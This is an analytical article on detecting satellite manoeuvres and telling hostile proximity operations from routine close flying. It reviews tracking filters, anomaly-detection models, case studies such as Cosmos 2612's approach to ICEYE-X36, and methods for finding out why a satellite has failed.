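Other researchers set the threshold differently. *How long can you trust a Starlink TLE?* (2026) defines a manoeuvre as any jump of more than 100 metres in the semi-major axis, a measure of the orbit's size. Zhou and colleagues try to avoid choosing a single threshold by hand. Their program takes a range of plausible starting orbits, finds the one that best fits the new measurement, and flags a manoeuvre if even that one fits badly. It repeats the test for wider and narrower ranges and combines the results. In simulations of spacecraft between the Earth and the Moon, its accuracy was as high as 99.33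 percent.

None of these methods can make up for a missing observation. On 16 October, the public record from 04:40 UTC implied that Cosmos 2612 would overtake ICEYE-X36 and move about 100 kilometres ahead of it. The next record, from 14:14, placed it about three kilometres behind. Anyone relying on the public catalogue would have been badly wrong about its position for up to nine and a half hours while it was closing in. Military operators and commercial trackers presumably had better data, but they too can detect a manoeuvre only at the next observation.

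### Filters that switch between motion models

When several sensors follow one satellite continuously, a program can check for manoeuvres as the measurements arrive. It usually does this with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the satellite's position and speed. Each new measurement moves the estimate part of the way towards the measured value, and further when the estimate is uncertain. A filter designed for a coasting satellite calculates a very small uncertainty after a while. If the satellite then fires its engine, the estimate adjusts too slowly and the filter may lose track of it.

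An interacting multiple model filter runs two such filters together. One models a coasting satellite and allows for very little unexplained acceleration, while the other models a manoeuvring satellite and allows for much more. After each measurement, the program raises the probability of whichever model predicted it better, and it declares a manoeuvre when the manoeuvre model passes 50 percent. The program also needs a preset probability that a coasting satellite will start manoeuvring before the next measurement. If this is too low, the program misses small burns, and if it is too high, it declares burns that never happened.

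The setting is difficult to adjust automatically because the program continually blends its two estimates. After a burn, the manoeuvre model pulls the coasting model towards the right answer, which hides the error that would have revealed the burn. Han, Choi and Kong (2026), in *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection*, avoid this by adding a separate coasting filter outside the blend. Its errors remain visible after a burn, and as they grow, the program treats a manoeuvre as more likely.

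In a simulation, four satellites with optical sensors tracked a geostationary target, taking measurements every minute. The method detected every forward burn of three metres per second, after a median of nine minutes. At one metre per second it detected 80 percent, after a median of 107 minutes, and at half a metre per second only 12 percent. A standard filter with a fixed setting detected the one-metre-per-second burns in 6 percent of runs, but it also reported a manoeuvre in 11 percent of the runs that had none, so its detections were worthless. The test ended 280 minutes after each burn, so some of the missed burns might have been detected later.

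A burn of only half a metre per second would move a spacecraft about 130 kilometres along the geostationary belt in a day, enough to reach a satellite 1,000 kilometres away in about a week. Ground telescopes can reveal far smaller burns, of a few centimetres per second, but only after the next set of observations. Continuous tracking is therefore most useful for larger burns, which it can detect within minutes.

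Han and colleagues also found that detecting manoeuvres faster produced more false declarations. Their method falsely declared a manoeuvre in 3.2 percent of 500 simulated runs, each covering about six hours of tracking with no manoeuvre. That is roughly one false declaration per satellite every eight days, about as often as a geostationary satellite makes a routine correction. A more sensitive setting halved the median delay for one-metre forward burns, to 52 minutes, but raised false declarations to 22 percent in a smaller set of 50 runs, which would be about one per satellite per day.

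These figures come from ideal conditions. With a measurement every 15 minutes, detection of the one-metre forward burns fell to 52 percent, and real sensors rarely observe any one satellite even that often. Other tests of tracking from space also depend on simulation. *Improved Uncooperative Spacecraft Maneuver Detection with Space-based Optical Observations* (2025) used real manoeuvres by two European Earth-observation satellites but simulated the satellite observing them.

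### Learning what is usual

Comparing a satellite's predicted and observed orbits can reveal a manoeuvre, but it cannot reveal that the satellite has stopped correcting its orbit, because the satellite then coasts exactly as predicted. The argument over Russia's Tundra satellites was about corrections that had stopped. To notice such a change, an analyst or program must know that the satellite normally makes a correction every few weeks.

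Such knowledge also helps to avoid false alarms when a geostationary satellite fires its engine on schedule. *PairWatch* (Kwon and Yoon, 2026) criticises detectors that examine each satellite in isolation for mistaking this routine station-keeping for hostile behaviour, and compares pairs of satellites instead.

A satellite can also be compared with its neighbours. *Starlink Constellation* (2026) describes a method that measures how far each satellite departs from the median of all those at the same height and tilt. If a solar storm thickens the upper atmosphere and slows the whole group, the median shifts too, so no single satellite stands out. This might work for the large low-orbit tracking constellation that the Pentagon is building, but it would be of little use for a handful of geostationary warning satellites.

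Learned models can in principle detect subtler patterns in how satellites behave, but they need examples. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers have few real observations with reliable labels and that operators find it hard to see why a model has flagged something. There are almost no confirmed hostile acts to learn from, so most researchers train a model on satellites' past behaviour and treat departures from it as suspicious.

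### Russian satellites before the invasion of Ukraine

Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, studied a whole country's satellites. They asked whether Russian satellites had behaved unusually before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and whether similar changes could warn of future wars.

Kurtenbach and colleagues selected 2,544 Russian objects, excluding known debris, and trained a separate model for each. The models were autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then try to reconstruct it. Each reduced the six numbers that describe an orbit to five and rebuilt the six from those. A network trained on normal records reconstructs unfamiliar records less accurately than similar ones, so a large reconstruction error indicates an anomaly. The researchers also trained the networks to group normal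 records tightly together. They collected five years of data, up to 23 August 2021, and got their best results by training on the last four.

Kurtenbach and colleagues then compared two six-month periods. From February to August 2021, the models flagged 1,634 of 842,269 observations, or 0.19 percent. In the six months before the invasion, they flagged 26,536 of 880,546, or 3.01 percent. Kurtenbach and colleagues describe this as an increase of 176 percent, but the rate rose more than fifteenfold. They divided the difference between the two rates by the average of the two, not by the earlier rate.

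The comparison is seriously flawed because the models' training data covers the first period but not the second. A model normally reconstructs its training data better than new data, so the rate would probably have risen even if Russia had changed nothing. The timing fits this explanation. Flags jumped from 671 in August 2021 to 4,297 in September, the first full month after the training data ended. They continued to increase, and over the two years after the invasion the models flagged 27.83 percent of observations. Kurtenbach and colleagues see this as a transformation in how Russia uses space, but it could equally mean that the models were going out of date.

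Orbits also drift without any manoeuvre. Air resistance gradually lowers satellites in low orbit, while the gravity of the Sun and Moon tilts the orbits of high ones. The sample was limited to objects still in orbit, but they did not have to be working, so it probably included many dead satellites that could not manoeuvre. After a few years of drift, such a satellite may have an orbit unlike any in the training data.

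Solar activity may have made this worse. It was at its lowest around the end of 2019, in the middle of the training period, and was rising by late 2021. A more active Sun heats and expands the upper atmosphere, which increases the drag on low satellites. Kurtenbach and colleagues did not control for this. They single out SamSat-218D, an educational satellite from a university in Samara. Its number of orbits per day rose rapidly just before the invasion, as happens when drag pulls a small satellite down. Drag cannot explain the anomalies among navigation satellites, which fly far above the atmosphere, but outdated models could.

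They also did not examine other countries' satellites. If American or European satellites had shown the same jump in September 2021, Russian war preparations could not have been the cause. They could also have trained models on data up to August 2020 and tested them on the following six months, which would have shown how quickly flags increase when no invasion is coming. The reported statistical test does not show what caused the jump. Its p-value of effectively zero means that chance would almost never produce a difference this large if the two periods had the same underlying rate. With 1.7 million observations, almost any difference would be statistically significant.

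The labels were weak as well. Kurtenbach and colleagues had no record of hostile or even deliberate acts, so they labelled values far outside the middle half of a satellite's own data as the true anomalies. Their best deep network achieved an F1 score of 0.764. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a method finds most of the labelled anomalies and flags little else. An isolation forest, a much simpler method that looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, scored 0.758. The deep network was therefore almost no better on this measure, which only shows how well each method reproduces a simple statistical rule.

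Russia may still have changed how it used its satellites before the invasion, but this study cannot show that it did. Kurtenbach and colleagues have better support for their more modest claim that their method can pick out objects for a person to examine. They recognise that the space environment and sensor calibration can produce anomalies, and they propose testing the method on other conflicts and on military exercises.

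### Earlier notice and more alerts

In the months before the invasion, the public catalogue added about 4,800 records a day for these Russian objects alone. No team of analysts could compare each record with years of the object's past behaviour. A program can do so within minutes of a record's arrival, and it keeps checking satellites that have done nothing unusual for years.

The main benefit of early detection for the operators of a warning satellite is time to respond. If they learn that a foreign spacecraft has started drifting towards their satellite several days before it arrives, they can request more observations, ask the other government what it is doing or prepare to move. If they first notice the spacecraft a few kilometres away, they may have to interpret its approach and defend against it at the same time. But detecting a single manoeuvre may not give them enough warning. Cosmos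 2612 adjusted the tilt of its orbit to match that of ICEYE-X36 five months before the encounter, but many imaging satellites at that height have orbits with a similar tilt. A program that only detected manoeuvres would have reported the burn without showing that it would lead to an encounter with ICEYE-X36.

The drawback is more alerts that nobody can immediately explain. In the study of Russian satellites, alerts rose from about nine a day to 144. Someone has to investigate these or decide to ignore them, and most will be harmless because attacks are so rare. In Breaking Defense's *To kill the kill chains*, Lieutenant Colonel Ashton Harvey of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, said that operators usually dismiss an unexpected finding as the program's mistake, even when the program is right. Pat Biltgen, who works on military AI at the consultancy Booz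 Allen, complained that one obvious error can make operators give up on a program that is almost always correct.

A crisis could make the alerts harder to interpret. The Space Force would probably call on its commercial reserve and point more sensors at the satellites that worried it most. More frequent observations would reveal small burns that had gone unnoticed, and would also give the software more chances to report manoeuvres that never happened. The number of alerts could then rise sharply even if the other side was behaving as before. An officer who compared this week's total with last week's might mistake the rise for preparations for an attack, unless the report also showed how much tracking had increased.

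## Telling a hostile approach from ordinary close flying

An operator who discovers that a foreign spacecraft has moved towards a warning satellite must decide whether the approach is hostile. The distance between the two is a poor guide, because satellites often come near one another for harmless reasons.

### Why closeness proves little

Many close encounters last less than a second. Primetimer's *Researchers warn of imminent collisions among low Earth orbit satellites* reports a calculation by Sarah Thiele and colleagues that satellites in the large low-orbit constellations pass within a kilometre of each other every 22 seconds. Two satellites crossing at 10 kilometres a second stay that close for at most a fifth of a second. Operators often manoeuvre to avoid such encounters. According to MIT AeroAstro's *Is low Earth orbit getting too crowded?*, the share of satellites making more than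 ten avoidance manoeuvres a month rose sevenfold between 2019 and early 2025, to 1.4 percent. A satellite that fires its engine near another may therefore be avoiding a collision.

A proximity operation lasts much longer than a passing encounter, because one spacecraft matches the other's orbit. In August 2022, Russia launched Cosmos 2558 into an orbit similar to that of USA 326, an American spy satellite, and it periodically came within 60 to 70 kilometres of USA 326. The Secure World Foundation, an American non-profit that tracks counterspace weapons, did not count this as a formal proximity operation, because the two satellites were neither close enough nor synchronised enough.

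Staying close for a long time can be harmless too. TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, two German radar satellites, fly as close as about 120 metres apart so that their combined images can show the height of the ground. In the geostationary ring, an owner often keeps several satellites in one slot so that the same fixed dishes on Earth can point at all of them. A slot 0.2 degrees wide spans about 150 kilometres.

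Some spacecraft approach others to inspect, refuel or repair them. In April 2021 an American servicing craft docked with an Intelsat communications satellite to keep it working. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) records that Britain and France have each carried out cooperative proximity operations with the United States, and that China probably ran a refuelling experiment for most of the second half of 2025. More countries also want "bodyguard" satellites to protect valuable ones, and a bodyguard that moved to block an intruder would be approaching a foreign spacecraft too.

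### Cosmos 2542 and USA 245

Russia launched Cosmos 2542 on 25 November 2019 into an orbit tilted within one degree of that of USA 245, an American spy satellite. Cosmos 2542 released a smaller satellite, Cosmos 2543, on 6 December. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-2-1v launches a possible military inspector satellite*, Russia's defence ministry described the mission as monitoring the condition of Russian satellites. The United States does not publish USA 245's orbit, so amateur observers had to work it out.

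Cosmos 2542 and USA 245 at first met every 11 or 12 days, according to posts by Michael Thompson, a graduate student in astrodynamics at Purdue University, cited in *Ordinary inspector or nasty foe* (Korso, 2020). That interval implies that one satellite took about half a minute longer than the other to orbit the Earth, so that one slowly lapped the other. In January 2020 Cosmos 2542 changed its orbit, which cut the difference to about one second, and it then stayed 150 to 300 kilometres from USA 245. A one-second difference produces a drift of only about 110 kilometres a day, which small corrections can cancel.

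The two satellites' orbital periods had become almost equal, which was suspicious even though neither orbit was remarkable by itself. An observer could notice the match while the satellites were still hundreds of kilometres apart.

Observers disagreed about how close the satellites came and which was following the other. The radio tracker Nico Janssen put the distance at between 655 and 1,341 kilometres in mid-February, while according to The Space Review the smaller satellite, Cosmos 2543, came within 20 kilometres several times. In *Re: Kosmos 2542/2543 vs USA 245?*, a 2 February post to a satellite observers' mailing list, Thompson (2020) wrote that USA 245 might have adjusted its orbit to drift away and that Cosmos 2542 had then manoeuvred to close in again. The Russian journalist Igor Lissov doubted this. Radio tracking measures a satellite's period accurately but its orbit's shape poorly,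 and Lissov thought it could confirm only one American manoeuvre since December. Because the timing of the burns was so uncertain, Lissov asked which satellite was really following the other. USA 245 raised its orbit by a few kilometres on 5 March, and the two drifted apart.

### Shijian-21 and the dead BeiDou

The Chinese satellite Shijian-21 went further and took hold of its target, the dead Chinese navigation satellite BeiDou-2 G2. Seradata's *Shi Jian 21 docks with Beidou 2 G2* dates the start of its approach to late December 2021. The American tracking company ExoAnalytic Solutions followed it by telescope as it moved around the BeiDou at closer and closer range.

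On 22 January 2022, Shijian-21 disappeared from its expected position for a few hours. It had docked with a dead BeiDou satellite in daytime, when telescopes cannot observe. Breaking Defense's *China's SJ-21 'tugs' dead satellite out of GEO belt* (2022) reports that the company tracking it later found it on a new path, pulling the BeiDou satellite out of the geostationary ring. Observers inferred the docking from what they saw before and after it. Kwon and Yoon later computed the two satellites' positions from public orbit records, but the smallest separation that day came out at 0.91 kilometres, so the records could not show whether the satellites had docked or narrowly missed each other.

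Shijian-21 also left the BeiDou in an orbit that the astronomer Jonathan McDowell called unusual. The orbit ranged from 290 to 3,100 kilometres above the geostationary ring, whereas operators usually leave dead geostationary satellites in a fairly circular orbit about 300 kilometres above it. Shijian-21 released the satellite on 26 January and returned to the ring. Todd Harrison, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Breaking Defense that observers could be sure of what the satellite did, but that the intent behind it was "a more subjective assessment". China had removed a piece of its own debris, and had also shown that it could seize a satellite and carry it off during a gap of a few hours in telescope coverage.

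### How PairWatch compares two satellites

Kwon and Yoon, of Korea University, designed PairWatch to find approaches like these in the public catalogue. The program compares pairs of objects, which avoids the false alarms that routine station-keeping sets off and lets it detect an approach even when the target does not manoeuvre.

For each pair, the program computes both satellites' positions every hour for 14 days, which gives 336 snapshots. It describes each snapshot with three numbers:

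- Range rate is the speed at which the distance between the satellites is changing. It is negative while they approach each other and positive while they separate.
- Relative speed is the size of the difference between their velocities, including any sideways motion.
- Plane angle is the angle between the planes of their two orbits.

Kwon and Yoon deliberately left distance out of their detector. In their examples of real approaches, the typical separation was comparable to the 205 kilometres between the GRACE-FO satellites, a harmless pair that measures Earth's gravity. A hostile operator can also choose how far away to wait, so a detector that relied on distance would be easy to evade.

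The program is a transformer, a neural network that learns which parts of a sequence to consider together. An existing design, the Anomaly Transformer, starts from the assumption that hours close together in time are related. PairWatch adds a second assumption, that hours with similar relative motion are related even when they are days apart. The expected strength of the link between hours *t* and *t*′ is

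*P* ∝ exp[−(*t* − *t*′)²/σ² − α*D*²/β²],

where *D* measures how different the satellites' relative motion was at the two hours. The numbers σ and β set how quickly the link weakens with time and with *D*, and α sets how much *D* matters.

An inspecting spacecraft typically approaches, slows to its lowest relative speed at the closest point, and leaves. Its departure looks like its approach in reverse, but the range rate has the opposite sign, so a simple comparison would treat the two as very different. Kwon and Yoon therefore calculate *D* from both the signed values and their absolute values. This makes an approach and a departure at the same speed count as more similar, relative to other hours. The network then reconstructs the whole sequence, and a poor reconstruction raises the score.

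### What the test showed

Kwon and Yoon assembled 359 windows, each covering one pair for 14 days. Only 11 contained real approaches, all by Russian satellites. Another 100 contained simulated approaches, and the rest showed harmless pairs. They reserved 186 windows for the test: all 11 with real approaches, 55 with simulated ones and 120 with harmless pairs.

Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen approach a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless window. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A figure below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score harmless windows higher than approaches.

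| Detector | All approaches, all harmless windows | Real approaches, all harmless windows | Real approaches, without TanDEM-X | Real approaches, TanDEM-X only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest (one satellite) | 0.600 | 0.228 | 0.175 | not reported |
| LSTM-AD | 0.957 | 0.810 | 0.906 | 0.60 |
| TranAD | 0.866 | 0.861 | 0.983 | 0.60 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.862 | 0.848 | 0.968 | 0.59 |
| PairWatch | 0.885 | 0.874 | 1.000 | 0.60 |

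The isolation forest examined one satellite at a time and scored 0.228 on the real approaches, much worse than guessing. It flagged routine burns by satellites in harmless pairs and did not flag targets that stayed passive. The other four detectors in the table, all neural networks given the same information about each pair, did far better. This is good evidence for examining satellites in pairs, although it does not show that PairWatch is the best way to do so.

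PairWatch was the only detector that scored every real approach higher than all 82 harmless windows outside the TanDEM-X formation, so a single threshold could separate the two groups. However, the margin was only 0.010, and Kwon and Yoon found the threshold from the test results instead of setting it beforehand. The 11 real approaches are also too few to establish how often PairWatch would miss one.

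Resampling cannot support Kwon and Yoon's argument that the separation is not an accident of a small sample. They report that it held in all 1,000 random resamples of these windows, but a resample only repeats some of the original windows and omits others. If every approach outscores every harmless window in the original set, the same must be true in any resample. Kwon and Yoon acknowledge that the data cannot distinguish PairWatch from TranAD by AUROC on real approaches.

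The harmless traffic in the test may also have been too easy to tell from hostile approaches. Starlink neighbours were about 6,900 kilometres apart, and two satellites from the A-Train, another harmless group, were about 3,200 kilometres apart. PairWatch did not receive these distances, but it could partly infer them from relative speed. Two satellites on the same circular orbit head in different directions because the orbit curves, and their velocities differ by 2π*d*/*T*, where *d* is the distance between them and *T* is the orbital period. With a period of 95 minutes, the difference is about 0.22 kilometres a second for satellites 200 kilometres apart and 7.6 for satellites 6,900 kilometres apart. When Kwon and Yoon removed relative speed from the program, AUROC on real approaches fell from 0.888 to 0.745, by far the largest drop for any of the three features. These figures average separate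 training runs, so they differ slightly from the table. PairWatch may have relied on closeness more than its design suggests.

Removing the plane angle made no difference, even though Cosmos 2542 had attracted attention by flying almost in USA 245's orbital plane. Many harmless pairs also share a plane, and an approaching craft may have matched its target's plane long before a 14-day window begins.

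All the neural detectors failed on TanDEM-X. The two German satellites circle each other in a helix, drawing together and apart twice in every orbit, so their motion has the same symmetry that PairWatch looks for in an inspection. Kwon and Yoon conclude that, at the accuracy of the public catalogue, only the mission's purpose distinguishes this formation from an inspection, and the data don't include it. A person could resolve this case by looking up who owns the satellites.

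### Learning the simulator instead of the approach

LSTM-AD, a network that predicts the next values in a sequence, had the best overall score in the test, 0.957, but was the worst of the four neural detectors at recognising real approaches. Kwon and Yoon traced this discrepancy to one comparison. LSTM-AD scored 0.98 at telling simulated approaches from TanDEM-X, but only 0.60 at telling real approaches from it. The two scores should have been similar if the network had learned what an approach looks like, so it had apparently learned to recognise some feature of the simulator's output instead.

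Researchers call this shortcut learning, which happens when a model relies on an accidental clue that gives the right answer on the test but will be missing in actual use. Simulated approaches outnumbered real ones five to one, and TanDEM-X supplied 38 of the 120 harmless windows, so comparing simulated approaches with TanDEM-X windows made up about a quarter of the overall score. Without that comparison, LSTM-AD falls to 0.949 and last place among the neural detectors, while PairWatch rises to 0.972 and first place.

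Kwon and Yoon do not make clear how LSTM-AD learned the simulator's patterns. They write in one place that the training data contained only harmless pairs, and in another that it included simulated approaches. Their warning still matters to anyone buying such a program, because real approaches are so rare that developers will keep using simulated ones. A buyer who saw only the overall score would have chosen the neural detector that was worst at finding real approaches.

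### An approach is not a purpose

Kwon and Yoon define a hostile approach as one towards a satellite owned by another party. Yet they describe their 11 real cases as approaches between Russian inspector satellites, either within the group of Cosmos 2542 and 2543 or within the group of Cosmos 2519, 2521 and 2523. They mention the shadowing of USA 245 as a reason for their work, but it does not appear to be among the test cases.

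Without retraining, PairWatch also scored Shijian-21's approach to the BeiDou satellite above all 82 harmless windows. This is encouraging because the orbit was much higher than in the Russian cases and the operator was Chinese. But both satellites again had the same owner. A rule that ignored pairs with the same owner would have cleared TanDEM-X, but it would also have dismissed every real event that PairWatch detected. These results show that PairWatch can recognise some proximity operations, but its ability to recognise hostile ones remains untested.

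Two Russian approaches show how similar the motion can be. In June 2020 Cosmos 2543 approached Cosmos 2535, another Russian satellite. Lissov calculated from public records that they were less than 100 metres apart, with a relative speed of under 10 centimetres a second, although the records are not that accurate. Russia later called this an inspection. In October 2026 Cosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, an American-owned satellite whose operator supplies images to Ukraine. Buitrago Montenegro calculates that they came within 0.79 kilometres, at a relative speed of about 8 centimetres a second, and that Cosmos 2612 stayed within five kilometres for more than 41 hours.

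Buitrago Montenegro, at the National University of Colombia, tested whether the second approach could have been accidental by projecting both satellites' orbits forward from several days before the encounter, without any further manoeuvres. From starting points about three and five days earlier, the satellites would have been some 340 kilometres apart at the time of closest approach and would never have come within five kilometres of each other. Buitrago Montenegro then removed each satellite's manoeuvres separately to find out which one had caused the approach. In every case that ruled out an accident, removing Cosmos 2612's manoeuvres put the prediction wrong by at least 29 times the expected error, while removing ICEYE-X36's put it wrong by no more than 1.2 times.

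The same method also identified a harmless pass. On 12 October the two satellites had come within 54 kilometres of each other at a relative speed of about 90 metres a second, and the projection reproduced this without any new manoeuvre. Buitrago Montenegro had revised the rules for assigning responsibility after seeing the first results, so they still need testing on other satellites, but the evidence that Cosmos 2612 caused the other approach is strong. The public catalogue omits USA 245's orbit, so nobody outside government could run such a test on that satellite with comparable data.

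Other observers broadly agreed about the distance. Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026) reports that the astronomer Marco Langbroek estimated it at between 26 and 470 metres. Novelly's *New image shows Russian approach of U.S. satellite* (2026) reports that the tracking company LeoLabs put it at roughly 500 metres, and that another company, Vantor, photographed Cosmos 2612 from orbit when the two were about a kilometre apart.

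Observers disagreed about why Cosmos 2612 approached the ICEYE satellite. In *Russia's "Cat-and-Mouse" Maneuvers Near ICEYE Radar Satellite* (David, 2026), Langbroek called the approach "completely non-consensual" and wondered whether it was the start of the first attack by one satellite on another. A source quoted in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft* (Wall, 2026) thought Russia was "demonstrating military prowess". *Checkmate?*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI of the Russian satellites' earlier approaches, had said Russia was unlikely to use so much fuel merely to intimidate. Cosmos 2612 has since withdrawn, and nobody has published evidence of damage.

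Buitrago Montenegro points out that an approach with the owner's consent would have left the same orbital record. ICEYE-X36 stayed passive, which is consistent with consent, but also with an operator who had not noticed the approach or could not move the satellite. The best evidence about purpose came from outside the orbital data. Russia was at war with Ukraine, which used the satellite's images, and Supercluster reports that a Russian diplomat had told the United Nations in 2022 that such satellites could become "a legitimate target for retaliation". This makes a hostile purpose more plausible, but it does not show whether the approach was a threat, an inspection or a rehearsal.

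Some researchers are adding other kinds of evidence to automated detectors. *Leveraging Orbital Dynamics with RF Signal Features* (2025) describes a classifier that combines satellites' motion with radio measurements to look for interference as well as proximity. This would help if an approaching craft had begun jamming a warning satellite, but not if it were waiting silently. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Empower Intelligence Analysis in the Space Domain*, an essay by Edmondson, a US Space Force officer writing in a personal capacity, proposes using AI to combine orbital data with other intelligence, partly because analysts struggle to tell Chinese commercial activity in space from military activity. The essay does not test such a system.

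A simpler check is who owns the two satellites. According to Buitrago Montenegro, Du and colleagues searched the public catalogue from 2020 to 2025 for pairs of satellites in similar orbital planes that stayed close for a long time. They found only a few unexplained cases between satellites of different countries. If such cases are also rare among satellites the catalogue omits, the program would only need to find them, and an analyst could examine each one.

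An operator might also move the satellite without waiting to learn why another is approaching. *I Can Hear You Coming* (2025) trained a program by trial and error to make such evasive moves while saving fuel and staying near the original orbit. The test used two real approaches by Russia's Luch satellites, which had come within 8.2 kilometres of one commercial geostationary satellite in 2022 and 4.5 kilometres of another in 2024. But the test replayed each Luch satellite's recorded path, so the intruder could not respond to the escape. A real intruder could follow, as Cosmos 2542 may have done when USA 245 appeared to drift away. Following would show that the intruder was pursuing the satellite, but not what its operator intended to do when it arrived.

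## Finding out why a satellite has failed

When a warning satellite stops sending data, its owner must first work out whether the fault lies in the satellite, the radio link or the ground station. Any of these can fail by accident or because someone attacked it. A satellite may also keep transmitting while bright light dazzles its sensors, or it may break apart. Engineers can often make a good guess within hours, but establishing the cause has usually taken weeks or months, and sometimes they never manage it.

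### Seven possible causes

Owners publish few of their investigations, so the times in this table are rough estimates.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Who holds the evidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component failure | Temperatures, voltages or pressures drift before the failure; the same part has failed on a sister satellite | Owner and manufacturer | Hours for first clues, months for a cause |
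| Debris strike | Sudden change in spin or orbit; new fragments; a catalogued object on a crossing path | Owner; military and commercial trackers | Days, but a strike by a very small object may leave no proof |
| Solar storm | High particle counts; faults on several satellites at once | Space weather agencies, which publish their data; other operators | Minutes to confirm a storm, weeks to link it to the fault |
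| Jamming | A strong signal on the satellite's frequency; service returns when the signal stops | Owner; radio monitoring companies | Minutes to detect, hours or days to locate the source |
| Laser | Intense light of one colour from one spot on the ground | Owner; operators of imaging satellites | Seconds to notice, days or weeks to confirm |
| Cyber attack | Unexplained commands; altered software or ground equipment | Owner, contractors and forensic firms | Hours to notice, weeks to trace |
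| Physical attack | A missile launch or a close approach beforehand; fragments afterwards | Military warning and tracking services | Minutes to detect a missile launch, days to analyse fragments |

Different causes can produce the same first symptom. On 11 February 2016 an American military weather satellite, DMSP-19, stopped responding to commands. SatNews' *DMSP Flight-19's Due Diligence Defines Anomaly Cause* (2016), published more than five months later, reports that investigators found a power failure that had affected the cryptographic equipment and kept commands from reaching the processor. An intruder who had tampered with the satellite's encryption could have caused the same symptom.

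Outsiders can sometimes work out part of why a satellite failed. When an older satellite in the same series, DMSP-F13, broke up in February 2015, the satellite observer Ted Molczan told SpaceNews that the main body was still fairly bright and had changed speed by perhaps only 0.13 metres per second. It had therefore probably lost little of its mass, and an exploding battery soon emerged as the likely cause. But only the Air Force had the data to find out why the battery exploded. Space Daily's *50 SW Completes DMSP Flight 13 Rupture Review* (2015) gives the official explanation, published that July, that years of compression had probably damaged wiring in the battery charger, which may then have short-circuited and overcharged the battery.

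Even a satellite's owner sometimes cannot explain why it failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *2006 Satellite Failure Remains a Mystery, NRO Says* reports that a formal investigation and three independent reviews could not determine what had failed on an American spy satellite. The lack of an innocent explanation is therefore only weak evidence of an attack.

### Infrared light from the Soviet Union in 1975

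On 18 October 1975, intense infrared light from the western Soviet Union reached an American warning satellite over the Indian Ocean. The magazine *Aviation Week*, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Blinding Satellites* (2004), reported that the light was 10 to 1,000 times as intense as that from a missile launch, a forest fire or a volcano. The magazine counted five such incidents by early December, at least one lasting more than four hours. In November, similar light affected the sensors that two other American satellites, in highly elliptical orbits, used to find the Earth's horizon. None of the satellites suffered any known permanent damage.

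Many Pentagon officials at first thought that the Soviet Union was testing lasers on the satellites, which would have broken an arms control agreement. Satellite photographs later confirmed a fire at a ruptured gas pipeline, according to a chronology of press reports on NASA's website (2023). Ruptures at other times and places apparently explained the later incidents. Just before Christmas, about nine weeks after the first incident, the new Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, told reporters that there was no evidence of lasers or a treaty violation, but declined to say how the Pentagon knew. In January, *Aviation Week* reported that the investigation was still going on.

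If two widely separated satellites record the same flash, it is much more likely to have come from a fire than from a laser. A fire shines in every direction and over a broad range of wavelengths, while a laser produces a narrow beam at one wavelength or a few. A well-focused infrared beam from a metre-wide mirror would be no more than about a kilometre across at geostationary orbit. A second satellite thousands of kilometres away would hardly detect it, but would easily detect a large fire.

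The weather can also help show whether a satellite was attacked. The U.S. Department of Defense's secret memo *Questions Brought up at the Presidential Visit to the National Command Center* (1978) judged that Soviet telescopes could find the warning satellites only on cloudless nights. An attacker would have had to find a satellite before aiming a laser at it, so thick cloud over a suspected laser site would have been evidence against an attack. The memo also judged that the Soviet Union probably had no laser able to damage the satellites or blind them permanently. This did not rule out temporary dazzling, which officials had suspected in 1975.

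Soviet engineers presumably knew within hours that their pipeline was burning. American officials could have asked Moscow, but Moscow was the suspected attacker, so they would have needed a way to check its answer, which the photographs gave them. The officials could not have offered the same proof to anyone else without revealing what their own satellites could photograph.

*US laser mirrors to Moscow*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that officials later attributed similar incidents, including one in late 1982, to the sun's reflection. *Pentagon seeks to detect laser attacks on satellites*, in Laser Focus World, reports that the Pentagon also experimented with ways to detect laser attacks on its satellites. A sensor that measured the wavelength and direction of the light could distinguish a laser from a fire almost at once.

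The Los Angeles Times article *Despite Thaw, U.S. Continues 'Hosing' of Soviet Satellites* describes how the United States aimed lasers in Hawaii at Soviet spy satellites. Some American officials called this harmless range-finding, while critics called it a deliberate attempt to blind the satellites. Since Americans disagreed about the purpose of their own lasers, Soviet analysts could hardly have been sure of it.

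### A warning satellite goes silent in 2008

DSP-23, the last satellite of the Defense Support Program, failed less than a year after its launch in November 2007. The US government said almost nothing about it. The Space Review's *The ongoing saga of DSP Flight 23* reports that an amateur observer noticed on 6 November 2008 that the satellite was no longer transmitting. By 24 November it was transmitting again, but weakly, and had begun to drift east.

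Even the date of the failure is uncertain. Reuters put it in mid-September, whereas *Secret inspection satellites boost space intelligence ops* (Covault, 2009) put it around 8 October, when the satellite did not complete a planned manoeuvre. An outside analyst looking for a cause would want to know whether a solar storm or a close approach came just before the failure, but with three weeks of doubt about the date, almost any event in that period could look relevant.

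Covault reported that the Pentagon sent two small experimental satellites, called MiTEx, to inspect DSP-23. One reached it around 23 December and the other flew past on 1 January. These visits came 11 to 16 weeks after the failure, depending on which dates are right. Close-up images might have shown a bent antenna or a hole made by a tiny meteoroid, and radio measurements might have revealed a faulty circuit. Neither method would necessarily have exposed a software error or a false command. Greg Roberts, who tracked the satellites from South Africa, had heard nothing about the results when he was interviewed for *Wandering U.S. Spy Satellite Prompts Continuing Concerns*.

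The inspectors took weeks partly because satellites move slowly from one position on the geostationary ring to another. An inspector 30 degrees away that drifts at three degrees a day needs ten days to arrive. Going faster takes more fuel, both to speed up and to stop. The United States now keeps surveillance satellites near the ring, which should shorten the wait, but an inspection would still probably take days unless a satellite was already close by.

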